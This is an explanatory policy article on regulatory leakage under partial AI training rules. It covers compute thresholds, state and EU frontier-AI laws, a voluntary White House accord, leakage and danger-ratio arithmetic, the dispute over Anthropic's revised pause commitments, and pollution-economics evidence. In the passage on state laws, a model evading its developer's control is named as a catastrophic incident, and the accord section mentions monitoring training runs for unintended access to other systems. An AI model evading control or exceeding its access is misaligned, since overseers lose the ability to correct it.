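# Regulatory leakage when AI training rules cover only some developers

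## Training rules and the developers they leave out

Regulatory leakage occurs when a rule restricting an activity causes an increase in that activity among those the rule doesn't cover. Economists developed the idea to study pollution. If a government taxes emissions from its own steelworks, foreign steelworks that don't pay the tax may produce more. The same question arises in artificial intelligence when a rule on developing large models applies to some developers (covered developers) but not to others because of their size, location or refusal to join (uncovered developers).

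Expected leakage depends on what a rule restricts. The main AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois require developers to assess risks, publish documents and report accidents. None limits the size of the models they may train, so much of the debate about leakage concerns proposed limits and possible voluntary pauses by companies.

### What a compute threshold measures

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data, or a large continuation of that computation. The model starts as many numerical parameters, also called weights, with more or less arbitrary values. A program adjusts the parameters step by step so that the model's outputs better fit the text, images or other data the developer supplies. Later stages adjust the parameters further, using selected examples (fine-tuning) or rewards for successful outputs (reinforcement learning).

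Compute is the processing work used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single addition or multiplication. For the common type of language model a rule of thumb gives the training compute C from the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D, the word fragments in the training data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. OLMo 2 32B, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about six trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP is more than eighty times as large. It would take about a month on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

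Regulators would rather base rules on dangerous capabilities than on amounts of compute, but *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is difficult. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and a developer may overlook them even after training. Many precautions also have to be in place before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. The paper therefore seeks a definition that covers models that *could* have such capabilities, and proposes training compute above some very large amount as a first filter. This filter is convenient because developers choose how much compute to use and can estimate it before training begins.

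Compute is also a crude filter. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that good data and new algorithms can produce leading performance without record amounts of compute, and the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. Their definition also leaves out narrow systems, even dangerous ones such as a program that searches for toxic molecules. They suggested covering these with other laws and expected regulators to refine the filter as they learned more.

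A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Crossing it can trigger any kind of duty, from publishing a web page to stopping work, so a rule's strictness depends on the duty as well as the threshold. What counts toward the threshold also matters. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds the compute of the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one long run into stages.

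The count leaves out most other uses of a laboratory's chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of competing laboratories that divide their compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research. The baseline puts 50 per cent into capability research and 5 per cent into safety, which leaves 45 per cent for customers. These figures are assumptions for a hypothetical period of very fast progress, not measurements, but they show why a company's total stock of chips is a poor guide to the size of its training runs.

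Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or modify them, complicate matters further. (Anderljung and colleagues use "open-source" in much this sense and include releases whose licences restrict use.) New York counts such publication as deployment, since its definition covers making a model available to third parties for use, modification or copying. The original developer therefore has to publish the same report as one that keeps its parameters secret. New York's definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. On that wording, someone who downloads the model and modifies it with a little extra compute does not become a frontier developer.

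### Duties, limits and pledges

Disclosure and safety duties allow a developer to train a model of any size, provided that it assesses the risks, documents its precautions and reports its findings to the public or the authorities. These duties can be costly and can embarrass a company into better behaviour, but they do not require it to train less.

Limits on training require developers to train less, or at least later. A cap forbids runs above a given size, a licence makes a run depend on a regulator's permission, and a pause stops some or all runs for a time. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing deployment, and potentially development, as one way to enforce safety standards. They also warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly. American state legislators have since taken up the less restrictive parts of that programme. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from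 the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state from 1 January 2027 unless they have a current disclosure statement on file. This is closer to registration than to a licence, because the items listed for the statement are the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons, and the clause does not let the state agency refuse a filing because a planned run looks dangerous. A company that does not file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the fees it owes. The yearly penalty is less than a tenth of one per cent of $500 million, the revenue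 above which the Act treats a developer as large. New York has a similar filing duty but requires renewal every two years instead of every year.

A company's own safety framework could create a binding limit on training. New York and Illinois both require large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a company promised in its framework to stop training at some level of risk, the state could fine it for continuing past that level. But neither act requires such a promise. Both require the developer to describe how it reviews risks when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and by then the training run is largely over. The company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within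 30 days.

Unlike both kinds of law, voluntary pledges can't be enforced in court, and their signatories can promise whatever they choose. A promise to halt all large runs for six months would restrict training more than any of the statutes here. The pledge that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is much milder.

### Whom the current rules bind

The table sets out five instruments as they stood in autumn 2026.

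| Rule | Who is bound | What it requires | Does it restrict training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Providers that place such models on the EU market; further duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data; for systemic-risk models also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No cap or licence; the Commission can act against a model's presence on the market |
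| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only where annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Transparency reports and incident reports; for large developers also a safety framework and risk assessments | No |
| New York RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027 | The same compute and revenue tests, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours; for large developers also a framework and a filed disclosure statement | No, though large developers must file before developing in the state |
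| Illinois SB 315 | The same compute and revenue tests | Much the same as New York, plus yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 | No, though large developers must file before developing in the state |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Six signatories: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator and a board committee | No |

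The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten times lower than the American one, and providers of general-purpose models have basic duties well below it. Above the threshold, the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk and imposes heavier duties, though the provider may try to rebut the presumption. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. The duties apply to providers who place a model on the European market, so they can cover foreign providers too. The European Commission's strongest remedy is to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. This remedy has little effect on a model that never reaches European users.

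The other two states modeled their laws on California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations, but most duties apply only to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU Act, under which similar disclosures go directly to regulators.

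California requires small developers to report basic details: the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part (Mayer Brown, 2025). They also send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state's emergency services office. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

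New York and Illinois shortened the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. Both states define catastrophic risk in almost the same way, as a material contribution to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Such an incident could, for example, involve a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The codified New York statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The framework duty in Illinois begins a year later.

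Audits set Illinois apart, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, give it the unredacted documents and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act and how good its internal controls are, but has no authority over how much the company trains.

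Congress may still change these laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would also cover only developers that train models above 10^26 operations. Its original version would bar states from imposing their own new requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, co-sponsor Lori Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. Until then, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

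The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and board oversight. The signed text, reproduced at length in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, commits each company to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment is roughly whether a model behaves as its developer intends). This monitoring also covers training runs, with attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats and unintended access to other systems. The signatories also accept that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

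According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord appoints no common auditor, prescribes no single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards in regular meetings. Gan adds that it sets no penalties and does not address how fast the laboratories develop AI. A signatory could double the size of its next training run and still meet every commitment.

### Three ways to fall outside a rule

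A developer may be too small for the rules to cover. The Allen Institute trained OLMo 2 32B with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the American threshold and the European presumption. The state laws measure size by revenue as well as compute, so a young company with billions from investors and hardly any sales could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and escape the framework and audit duties. It would still have to publish a transparency report and report incidents to the state, but the pressure to do so is weak in New York and Illinois, where the civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers. New York also exempts universities in the state for academic research on AI models and, by name, the Empire AI consortium.

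Other developers are left out because they are outside the law's territory. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has revenue far above $500 million and trains its own Doubao models. If it trains a model in China and offers it only there, the New York statute does not apply, however large the training run, because nobody develops, deploys or operates the model in New York. If someone runs a foreign open-weight model on a server in Manhattan, the model is arguably operating in New York, so the statute may cover its developer. The harder problem is then enforcing the law against a company with no office or assets in the state.

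A pledge covers only the companies that sign it. Amazon and Microsoft both train their own large models, but neither is among the six companies that signed the Accord in September. State laws can still bind them because they are American companies with large revenues. A developer can therefore be covered by one rule but not another, so "uncovered" has meaning only in relation to a particular rule.

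### Counting activity instead of firms

It is tempting to judge a rule by the number of developers it binds. Six signatories sound like few, in a world with hundreds of organisations that train models. For the question of leakage that number is close to useless, because developers differ so much in what they do. Coverage is the share of the risky activity that a rule binds:

coverage = risky activity of covered developers ÷ risky activity of all developers

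In an invented example, a hundred developers together use 100 units of training compute a year. Five large ones use 18 units each, and the other ninety-five share the remaining 10. A rule that binds only the five large developers covers 5 per cent of the firms and 90 per cent of the compute. If one of the five moves outside the rule's reach, the share of compute covered drops to 72 per cent. Extending the rule to fifty of the small developers would add back only about five percentage points. A regulator with limited staff would do better to keep the fifth large developer covered than to add the fifty small ones.

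The answer also depends on which activity one considers risky. If the danger lies only in runs above 10^26 FLOP, and none of the ninety-five small developers can afford one, the rule in the example covers every dangerous run. If people can do serious harm by modifying open-weight models, a measure based on training compute will overstate coverage, since modifications take little compute and could be just as dangerous. Counting models above a threshold gives a different figure, because a run just over the threshold counts the same as one ten times as large.

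The shares are hard to establish for real developers. Neither New York nor Illinois lists training compute among the required contents of transparency reports or company filings. Illinois will publish the names of the large developers that file, which should give an official count of firms from 2027. Outsiders will still have to work out the amounts of compute by estimating parameters and training data, which many companies keep secret. Gan's model has three frontier laboratories, a number taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not from a survey of the industry. A run that uses 100,000 chips for a month is probably beyond most organisations, so a rule aimed at such runs can have high coverage while applying to very few developers.

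Coverage will also change over time. In Gan's calibration, a laboratory's compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about 20 months if it kept spending the same share of its compute on its largest run. A fixed threshold would then cover more developers every year without any change in the law, though a revenue test would still exempt some of them from the heavier duties.

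High coverage leaves less activity outside a rule at the start, but it does not determine how uncovered developers will respond. Economists measure that response with the leakage rate, which is the rise in activity among uncovered developers divided by the fall among covered ones.

A limit on training could slow the developers it binds and lead others to do more of the same work. If those others take fewer precautions, the limit could leave people in greater danger than before.

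## How leakage is measured and when it makes a rule harmful

A limit on training can push some work to uncovered developers and still make people safer. The outcome depends on how much work moves and how much more dangerous it is in its new place. The leakage rate, L, measures how much moves:

L = rise in risky activity among uncovered developers ÷ fall in risky activity among covered developers

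Both changes are measured against a counterfactual, which is what the developers would have done in the same period without the rule. Comparing one year with the next gives the wrong answer in an industry that grows as fast as AI. Suppose that covered developers used 200 units of training compute last year and would have used 400 this year, while uncovered developers used 50 and would have used 100. A cap holds the covered developers to 300 units, and the uncovered ones reach 130. The cap has cut covered activity by 100 units and added 30 units of uncovered activity, so L is 30 per cent. A comparison of the two years would miss the cut, because covered activity still grew by 100 units and uncovered activity by 80.

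Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it from earlier trends, published plans or a similar group that the rule did not affect. Small errors in that estimate can change the leakage rate substantially. In the example, the rate drops to 15 per cent if uncovered developers would have used 115 units without the cap, and rises to 45 per cent if they would have used 85. Estimates for AI could easily be wrong by that much, because few companies train the largest models, many keep their compute use secret, and a single training run can change a year's total.

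The length of the measurement period also affects the leakage rate, L. If covered developers pause for six months and then carry out the postponed runs, their activity over two years may hardly fall. Because L is calculated by dividing by that fall, even a modest shift can produce a very large leakage rate. For the same reason, L means little for disclosure laws and is useful only for caps, licences and pauses.

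A leakage rate above 100 per cent means that total activity rises. A negative leakage rate means that the rule leads uncovered developers to do less too, perhaps because they build on models that covered developers have stopped releasing. At minus 20 per cent, a cut of 100 units by covered developers reduces total activity by 120 units.

### Problems that resemble leakage

In the example, uncovered developers would have used 100 units with or without the cap. Those units reflect incomplete coverage, which limits what the cap can achieve but isn't caused by it. Counting all 130 units as leakage, instead of the 30 that the cap added, would overstate leakage more than fourfold.

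Avoidance occurs when a covered developer rearranges its work to escape the rule. It might stop a training run just below the compute threshold and make up the difference with better data. If the resulting model is just as dangerous, risky activity has not fallen, and the calculation should not count a reduction. If the developer instead moves the run to a foreign subsidiary that the rule does not bind, the subsidiary is an uncovered developer and its run counts as leakage.

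A developer that refuses to join a pause benefits from the restraint of those who do join. Economists call this free-riding, and it can happen without any leakage, since the developer may just carry on with its existing plans. A race to the bottom usually means that one government weakens its rules to attract companies and other governments follow. The leakage rate describes how developers respond to a given rule, whereas in a race to the bottom the rules change.

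### The danger ratio

Uncovered developers may test their models less, guard them less well against theft, or release them with weaker safeguards. The danger ratio, d, is the risk per unit of activity at uncovered developers divided by the risk per unit at covered ones. If a unit of covered activity carries one unit of risk, a rule that cuts covered activity by A units removes A units of risk. It also adds L × A units of uncovered activity, each with a risk of d. Therefore:

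change in total risk = −A + (L × A × d) = −A × (1 − L × d)

When risks add up in this way, a partial rule lowers total risk only if L × d is below 1. In the example, covered developers cut 100 units and uncovered developers add 30. If uncovered work is twice as dangerous, those 30 units add 60 units of risk, and total risk falls by 40. If it is four times as dangerous, they add 120, and total risk rises by 20. Total risk stays the same when uncovered work is 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, times as dangerous.

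The table gives the change in total risk for a cut of 100 units at other leakage rates.

| Leakage rate | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 4 | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | −120 | −140 | −180 | None |
| 10% | −90 | −80 | −60 | 10 |
| 30% | −70 | −40 | +20 | 3.3 |
| 50% | −50 | 0 | +100 | 2 |
| 100% | 0 | +100 | +300 | 1 |

Coverage does not appear in the break-even condition, but it affects how much a rule can reduce total risk. At a danger ratio of 2, total risk in the example would be 600 units without the cap, with 400 from covered developers and 200 from uncovered ones. The cap reduces the total to 560, or by about 7 per cent.

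The relevant danger ratio compares the work that the rule adds with the work that it removes. The two may differ in type as well as in how carefully developers do them. If a cap prevents a few record-breaking runs and uncovered developers respond with more runs well behind the frontier, the added work could be less dangerous per unit even if those developers are careless. It could be far more dangerous if they instead publish powerful open-weight models.

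A rule can also change how carefully developers do their remaining work, which the simple condition leaves out. Suppose the covered developers use the time they gain to make their remaining 300 units 10 per cent less risky, which removes another 30 units of risk. At a danger ratio of 4, the cap would then lower total risk by 10 units instead of raising it by 20. The condition also fails where risks cannot be added together, for example if one uncontrolled system anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

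### The argument that restraint backfires

Opponents of partial limits and unilateral pauses often argue that restraint by some developers makes everyone less safe. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Covered developers slow down.
2. Uncovered developers are able to take up the work.
3. The slowdown gives them a reason to do so.
4. Their work is more dangerous.
5. The danger they add exceeds the danger that the covered developers remove.

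The first three premises are empirical. The fourth is mostly empirical, but it also requires a judgement about how to weigh different harms, such as an accident against the loss of political freedom. The fifth can be checked by arithmetic once the quantities are known. It does not follow from the other four, because when L is 30 per cent and d is 2, they are all true and the rule still helps.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied on an argument of this kind when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. It had described the earlier policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains a general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates the precautions it will take whatever its competitors do from stricter ones it recommends for the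 whole industry.

Anthropic's reason was that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. It wrote that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe". The least careful companies would then determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones could no longer contribute safety research. Anthropic said only that this could happen, without estimating how likely it was, and added that the situation had not yet arisen. Both statements also appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

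In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. He argued that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He saw no way to persuade them otherwise, given the technology's economic and military value and the lack of any means of enforcement.

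Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thought some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He expected it to energise them and probably help them raise money and recruit staff. He therefore rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player would prefer joint restraint to a race but nobody dares to go first. He thought some of Anthropic's competitors would not want joint restraint at all.

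Both men have a financial interest in the question. Amodei runs Anthropic. Karnofsky works there, and he disclosed in 2023 that he had a stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president. Their interest is a reason to want evidence from people outside the company, though it doesn't refute the argument.

#### Harm without leakage

Anthropic's scenario does not require leakage, because the competitors that keep training need not train more than they had planned. The same is true of the authoritarian countries Amodei describes. If L is zero, the simple condition implies that a pause always lowers risk. For a pause to do harm in that case, the paused company's work must have been making other developers' AI safer, through its research, its example or its political influence.

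The condition can include this effect. Let b be the protection that each unit of covered activity provides, in the same units of risk. A partial rule then lowers total risk only if:

L × d + b < 1

With no leakage, a pause backfires only if b is greater than 1, meaning that the company's training prevents more risk than it creates. Anthropic's leaders believe something close to this about their company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's founding idea as reducing the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company did not exist. With leakage, a smaller loss of protection is enough to make the pause backfire. If L is 30 per cent and d is 2, the pause does harm once b exceeds 0.4.

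It is unclear how much a pause would reduce protection. A company that stops training can move staff and chips to safety research. In Gan's baseline, moving a tenth of a laboratory's capability compute to safety research would double the compute for safety. But during a long pause, the company could lose customers, income and access to the most capable models for study. So a short pause might increase safety research, while a long one might reduce it.

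#### When the careful leave

In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky described another way restraint could backfire. If a rule has many loopholes or weak enforcement, compliance depends largely on each developer's conscience. People who worry about the risks may then withdraw from AI development altogether, while people who worry less race ahead. This can happen even among developers the rule formally covers.

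Suppose careful developers as a group use 100 units of compute at a risk of 1 per unit, and careless developers use another 100 at a risk of 4 per unit, for a total risk of 500. A loose rule leads the careful developers to stop, while the careless ones ignore it and add 20 units. The average risk per unit rises from 2.5 to 4, but total risk falls to 480. If the careless developers added 30 units instead, total risk would rise to 520. A shift toward careless developers therefore doesn't show that a rule has done harm, unless the careful ones also provided much of the protection against everyone else's work.

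Karnofsky thought a partial rule could do good or harm. In his view, a US law banning training runs larger than those of the time would probably be good if it had broad public support and lasted until there was a convincing way to limit the risks. This held even if enforcement was weak at home and had not yet progressed abroad, because the ban would show other countries how serious the threat was. He expected a pause to be harmful if it rested on executive orders that the next government would probably overturn, was enforced patchily, and had no effect on hardware or algorithms. He had little confidence in either judgement.

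### How critics answer the premises

A promise to pause may not slow anyone down. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, say they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. The old policy also had an escape clause. The broader form of that clause, in the policy's second version, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the American government to act. So the old promise already allowed for the situation that Anthropic used to justify dropping it.

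The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the change is larger than this suggests, because version 3.0 lets Anthropic be the first to cross a threshold, even if the additional risk is not small. The escape clause only let it follow a reckless competitor across.

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two cases, both involving models that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. It will then delay until its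 own precautions are as good as theirs. Leakage should do little harm in either case, because a large lead means that nobody else is ready to take up the work, and careful competitors would bring the danger ratio close to 1. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies, so the promises may seldom lead to a delay.

The claim that others can take up the work needs evidence about their chips, staff, money and knowledge. Amodei bases it on the simplicity of the recipe for AI, which he says is essentially the right combination of data and computation. But he also proposes denying authoritarian countries chips and chipmaking equipment, which he thinks could slow them by a few years. Democratic countries could use that lead to build AI more carefully, under a common legal framework for their own companies. If this would work, authoritarian countries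 can't take up the work at will, and the disagreement is partly about how large the lead is and how much of it to use this way.

Amodei's later proposals go further in this direction. In November 2026 he still called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, but he was now convinced that developers needed to slow down. He proposed laws that would regulate the pace of frontier development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He also announced initial voluntary steps by Anthropic.

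Even capable rivals need a reason to do more than they had already planned. A laboratory that already uses every chip it can get cannot respond much to a competitor's pause unless the pause brings it more investors, customers or staff. Karnofsky expects that a pause would do so. Williams and Freund argue that a pause could also have an effect in the other direction, because it would credibly signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might prompt action to solve the collective problem. They doubt that a published report of unacceptable risk would have the same effect if the company deployed the model anyway.

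Karnofsky replies that in the current political climate a company that paused alone would look deluded. He also thinks the leader of a race can propose a halt more credibly than a company that has fallen behind. He accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in other circumstances but doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a binding promise. The two sides disagree about how investors, competitors and officials would react to a costly pause, and no leading developer has paused long enough to test this.

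Giving up a promise can also change what rivals do. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable transparency. thezvi expects it to make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety. If they are right, a fair comparison would look at how rivals respond to a pause and how they respond to a public statement that pausing alone would hurt any developer too much.

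Amodei believes that companies copy one another's precautions. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. If restraint spread this way, leakage could be negative. But his evidence is anecdotal, and adopting a practice that helps attract staff is a much smaller sacrifice than going months without training.

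Researchers have done little measurement to test the premise that uncovered work is more dangerous. A developer's caution can change. If a careful company speeds up to match a careless one, it becomes less careful, which would narrow the gap between them. Calling a government authoritarian does not settle the danger ratio either, because a state can be repressive at home without being more likely to lose control of an AI system or attack its neighbours. However, its repression may itself be one of the harms to count.

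Companies also have an incentive to exaggerate how dangerous their competitors are. thezvi fears that pointing to a worse rival will become a nearly universal excuse for going ahead. Version 3.0 partly guards against this. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies its own work partly by comparison with other developers, it must publish an analysis of how its capabilities and precautions compare with theirs. Its board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the analysis. This could eventually produce some evidence about the danger ratio, but Anthropic would still be judging its competitors on incomplete information.

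Nobody in this dispute has offered estimates of L, d and b showing that the added danger exceeds the danger removed, so Anthropic's "could" is fair. That possibility supports keeping the option to continue when a competitor is close behind and much more careless, but not a general claim that partial restraint makes the world less safe, which would require showing that the losses usually exceed the gains.

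Some critics reject the calculation itself. thezvi cites the view that a decent company should not impose a serious risk of extinction on the planet, whatever its competitors do. Others object mainly to the broken promise. Oliver Habryka, whom thezvi quotes at length, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But he also calls the old policy unworkable and thinks pausing because of it would have been a mistake. Williams and Freund are less critical. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not follow.

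The loss of trust matters for leakage because companies that promise to pause if others do must believe one another. The commentator davidad, quoted by thezvi, argues that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have been first steps towards an agreement among many countries, but no longer do. On this view, one company's pledge was valuable mainly because it might lead to wider coverage. Weakening such a pledge could make that coverage harder to achieve.

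One way to reduce leakage is to extend the rules to the developers they don't cover. Anthropic says that third parties should ideally oversee all relevant frontier developers and that countries should harmonise their rules. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic's own reasoning requires it to campaign harder for such regulation than it has. The second part of thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticises Anthropic for describing what the whole industry must do to keep people safe without committing to do as much itself, even though anything less is insufficient by Anthropic's own standard.

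## Evidence from pollution, electricity and banking

None of the main AI laws caps training, so nobody has been able to measure how much work a cap would push to uncovered developers. Economists have studied the same question in other industries since the 1970s. They have simulated pollution rules before governments adopted them, and compared factories, power stations and banks before and after a rule changed. The simulations often predict more leakage than researchers later observe, although leakage has been heavy in some markets.

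### Pollution haven effect and pollution haven hypothesis

*Trade, Growth and the Environment* (Copeland and Taylor, 2003) separates two claims that earlier research often blurred together. The pollution haven effect means that stricter environmental rules in one place reduce its net exports of, or investment in, polluting goods. The pollution haven hypothesis is the stronger claim that differences in rules determine where polluting industry locates under free trade. The effect can exist even if the hypothesis is false. For example, a country that tightens its rules may lose a few steelworks but still export steel because it has plentiful capital, good railways and experienced engineers.

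A model from Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, makes the difference precise. Let τ be the charge on a unit of pollution at home and τ* the lower charge abroad. Let c and c* be the costs of ordinary inputs (labour and capital) in the two places, and let α be the share of an industry's revenue that goes on pollution charges. If both charges are high enough for firms to spend money on reducing pollution, home producers are cheaper when:

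c ÷ c* < (τ* ÷ τ)^(α ÷ (1 − α))

If the home pollution charge is twice the foreign one, an industry that spends 5 per cent of its revenue on pollution charges needs ordinary inputs about 4 per cent cheaper than its foreign rivals' to stay competitive. An industry that spends 30 per cent needs them to be about 26 per cent cheaper. Raising the home charge increases the advantage every industry needs, so some move abroad, which is the pollution haven effect. How many dirty industries the country keeps also depends on the relative cost of its ordinary inputs, which has nothing to do with pollution rules.

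Copeland and Taylor judge that the effect has strong support in theory and growing support in evidence, whereas the hypothesis has little of either. Until the late 1990s, most economists thought that environmental rules hardly affected trade or investment. Their studies mostly compared places at a single point in time, which can hide an effect. For example, a region with a good port may attract heavy industry and then adopt strict rules because of the smoke, so that strict rules appear to go with more industry.

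Levinson and Taylor identified another distortion. Researchers often measured how strict pollution rules were by what firms spent on reducing pollution, as a share of the value they added. But if foreign production becomes cheaper for reasons unrelated to the rules, the dirtiest industries in a sector move abroad first. The industries that remain are cleaner, so the sector's average spending on pollution control falls as its imports rise. This makes it look as if costly rules keep imports out.

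To avoid these problems, they tracked changes in trade with Canada and Mexico for about 130 American manufacturing sectors from 1977 to 1986. They also predicted each sector's pollution costs from where polluting industries were located within the United States, so that changes in foreign competition would not distort the measure. With this correction, a 1 per cent rise in pollution costs increased net imports by 0.4 per cent from Mexico and 0.6 per cent from Canada. Without it, the figures were 0.2 and 0.4 per cent.

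For the average industry, the additional net imports came to 10 per cent of the total growth in trade volume over the period. The rules therefore increased net imports, but trade grew mostly for other reasons. These figures measure the value of goods crossing a border, not the change in pollution on either side, so they are not leakage rates.

The same distinction applies to AI. A strict American rule would plausibly push some training abroad, which is the counterpart of the pollution haven effect. The pollution haven hypothesis corresponds to the stronger claim that AI development will settle wherever the rules are weakest. Supporting that claim would require evidence that rules matter more than chips, electricity, staff and investors.

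### How a rule moves pollution

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) is the best recent review. In these systems, a government limits total emissions and issues permits that firms can buy and sell. The review covers 64 studies, after excluding those with a medium or high risk of bias, and sorts leakage by the channel through which it occurs.

The most familiar channel for leakage is lost market share. Covered producers pay for permits and raise their prices, so some customers switch to uncovered producers. This can happen within weeks if the uncovered producers have spare capacity. Investment responds more slowly. A company may keep running a steelworks it has already paid for but build the next one where permits aren't needed. Because a new plant may run for decades, this kind of leakage can last much longer than a shift in sales.

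Leakage can also occur even when no customer switches and no plant moves. If covered producers burn less coal, oil and gas, world fuel prices fall, and everyone outside the rule can afford to burn more. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes Kuik and Gerlagh's simulation of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that obliged industrialised countries to limit emissions. Cheaper energy was the main cause of leakage in the simulation, and the central estimate of leakage was 11 per cent, with a range of 6 to 17 per cent.

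Other channels can reduce pollution from firms the rule doesn't cover. Covered firms may develop cleaner technology that uncovered firms then adopt. *Negative Leakage*, a 2014 paper by Baylis, Fullerton and Karney, is associated with a less obvious mechanism, which Chen and colleagues call the abatement resource effect. Cutting emissions takes workers, equipment and capital, which covered firms may draw away from the rest of the economy. If a power company hires engineers to rebuild its plants, an uncovered factory that wanted the same engineers may have to produce less, and so pollute less.

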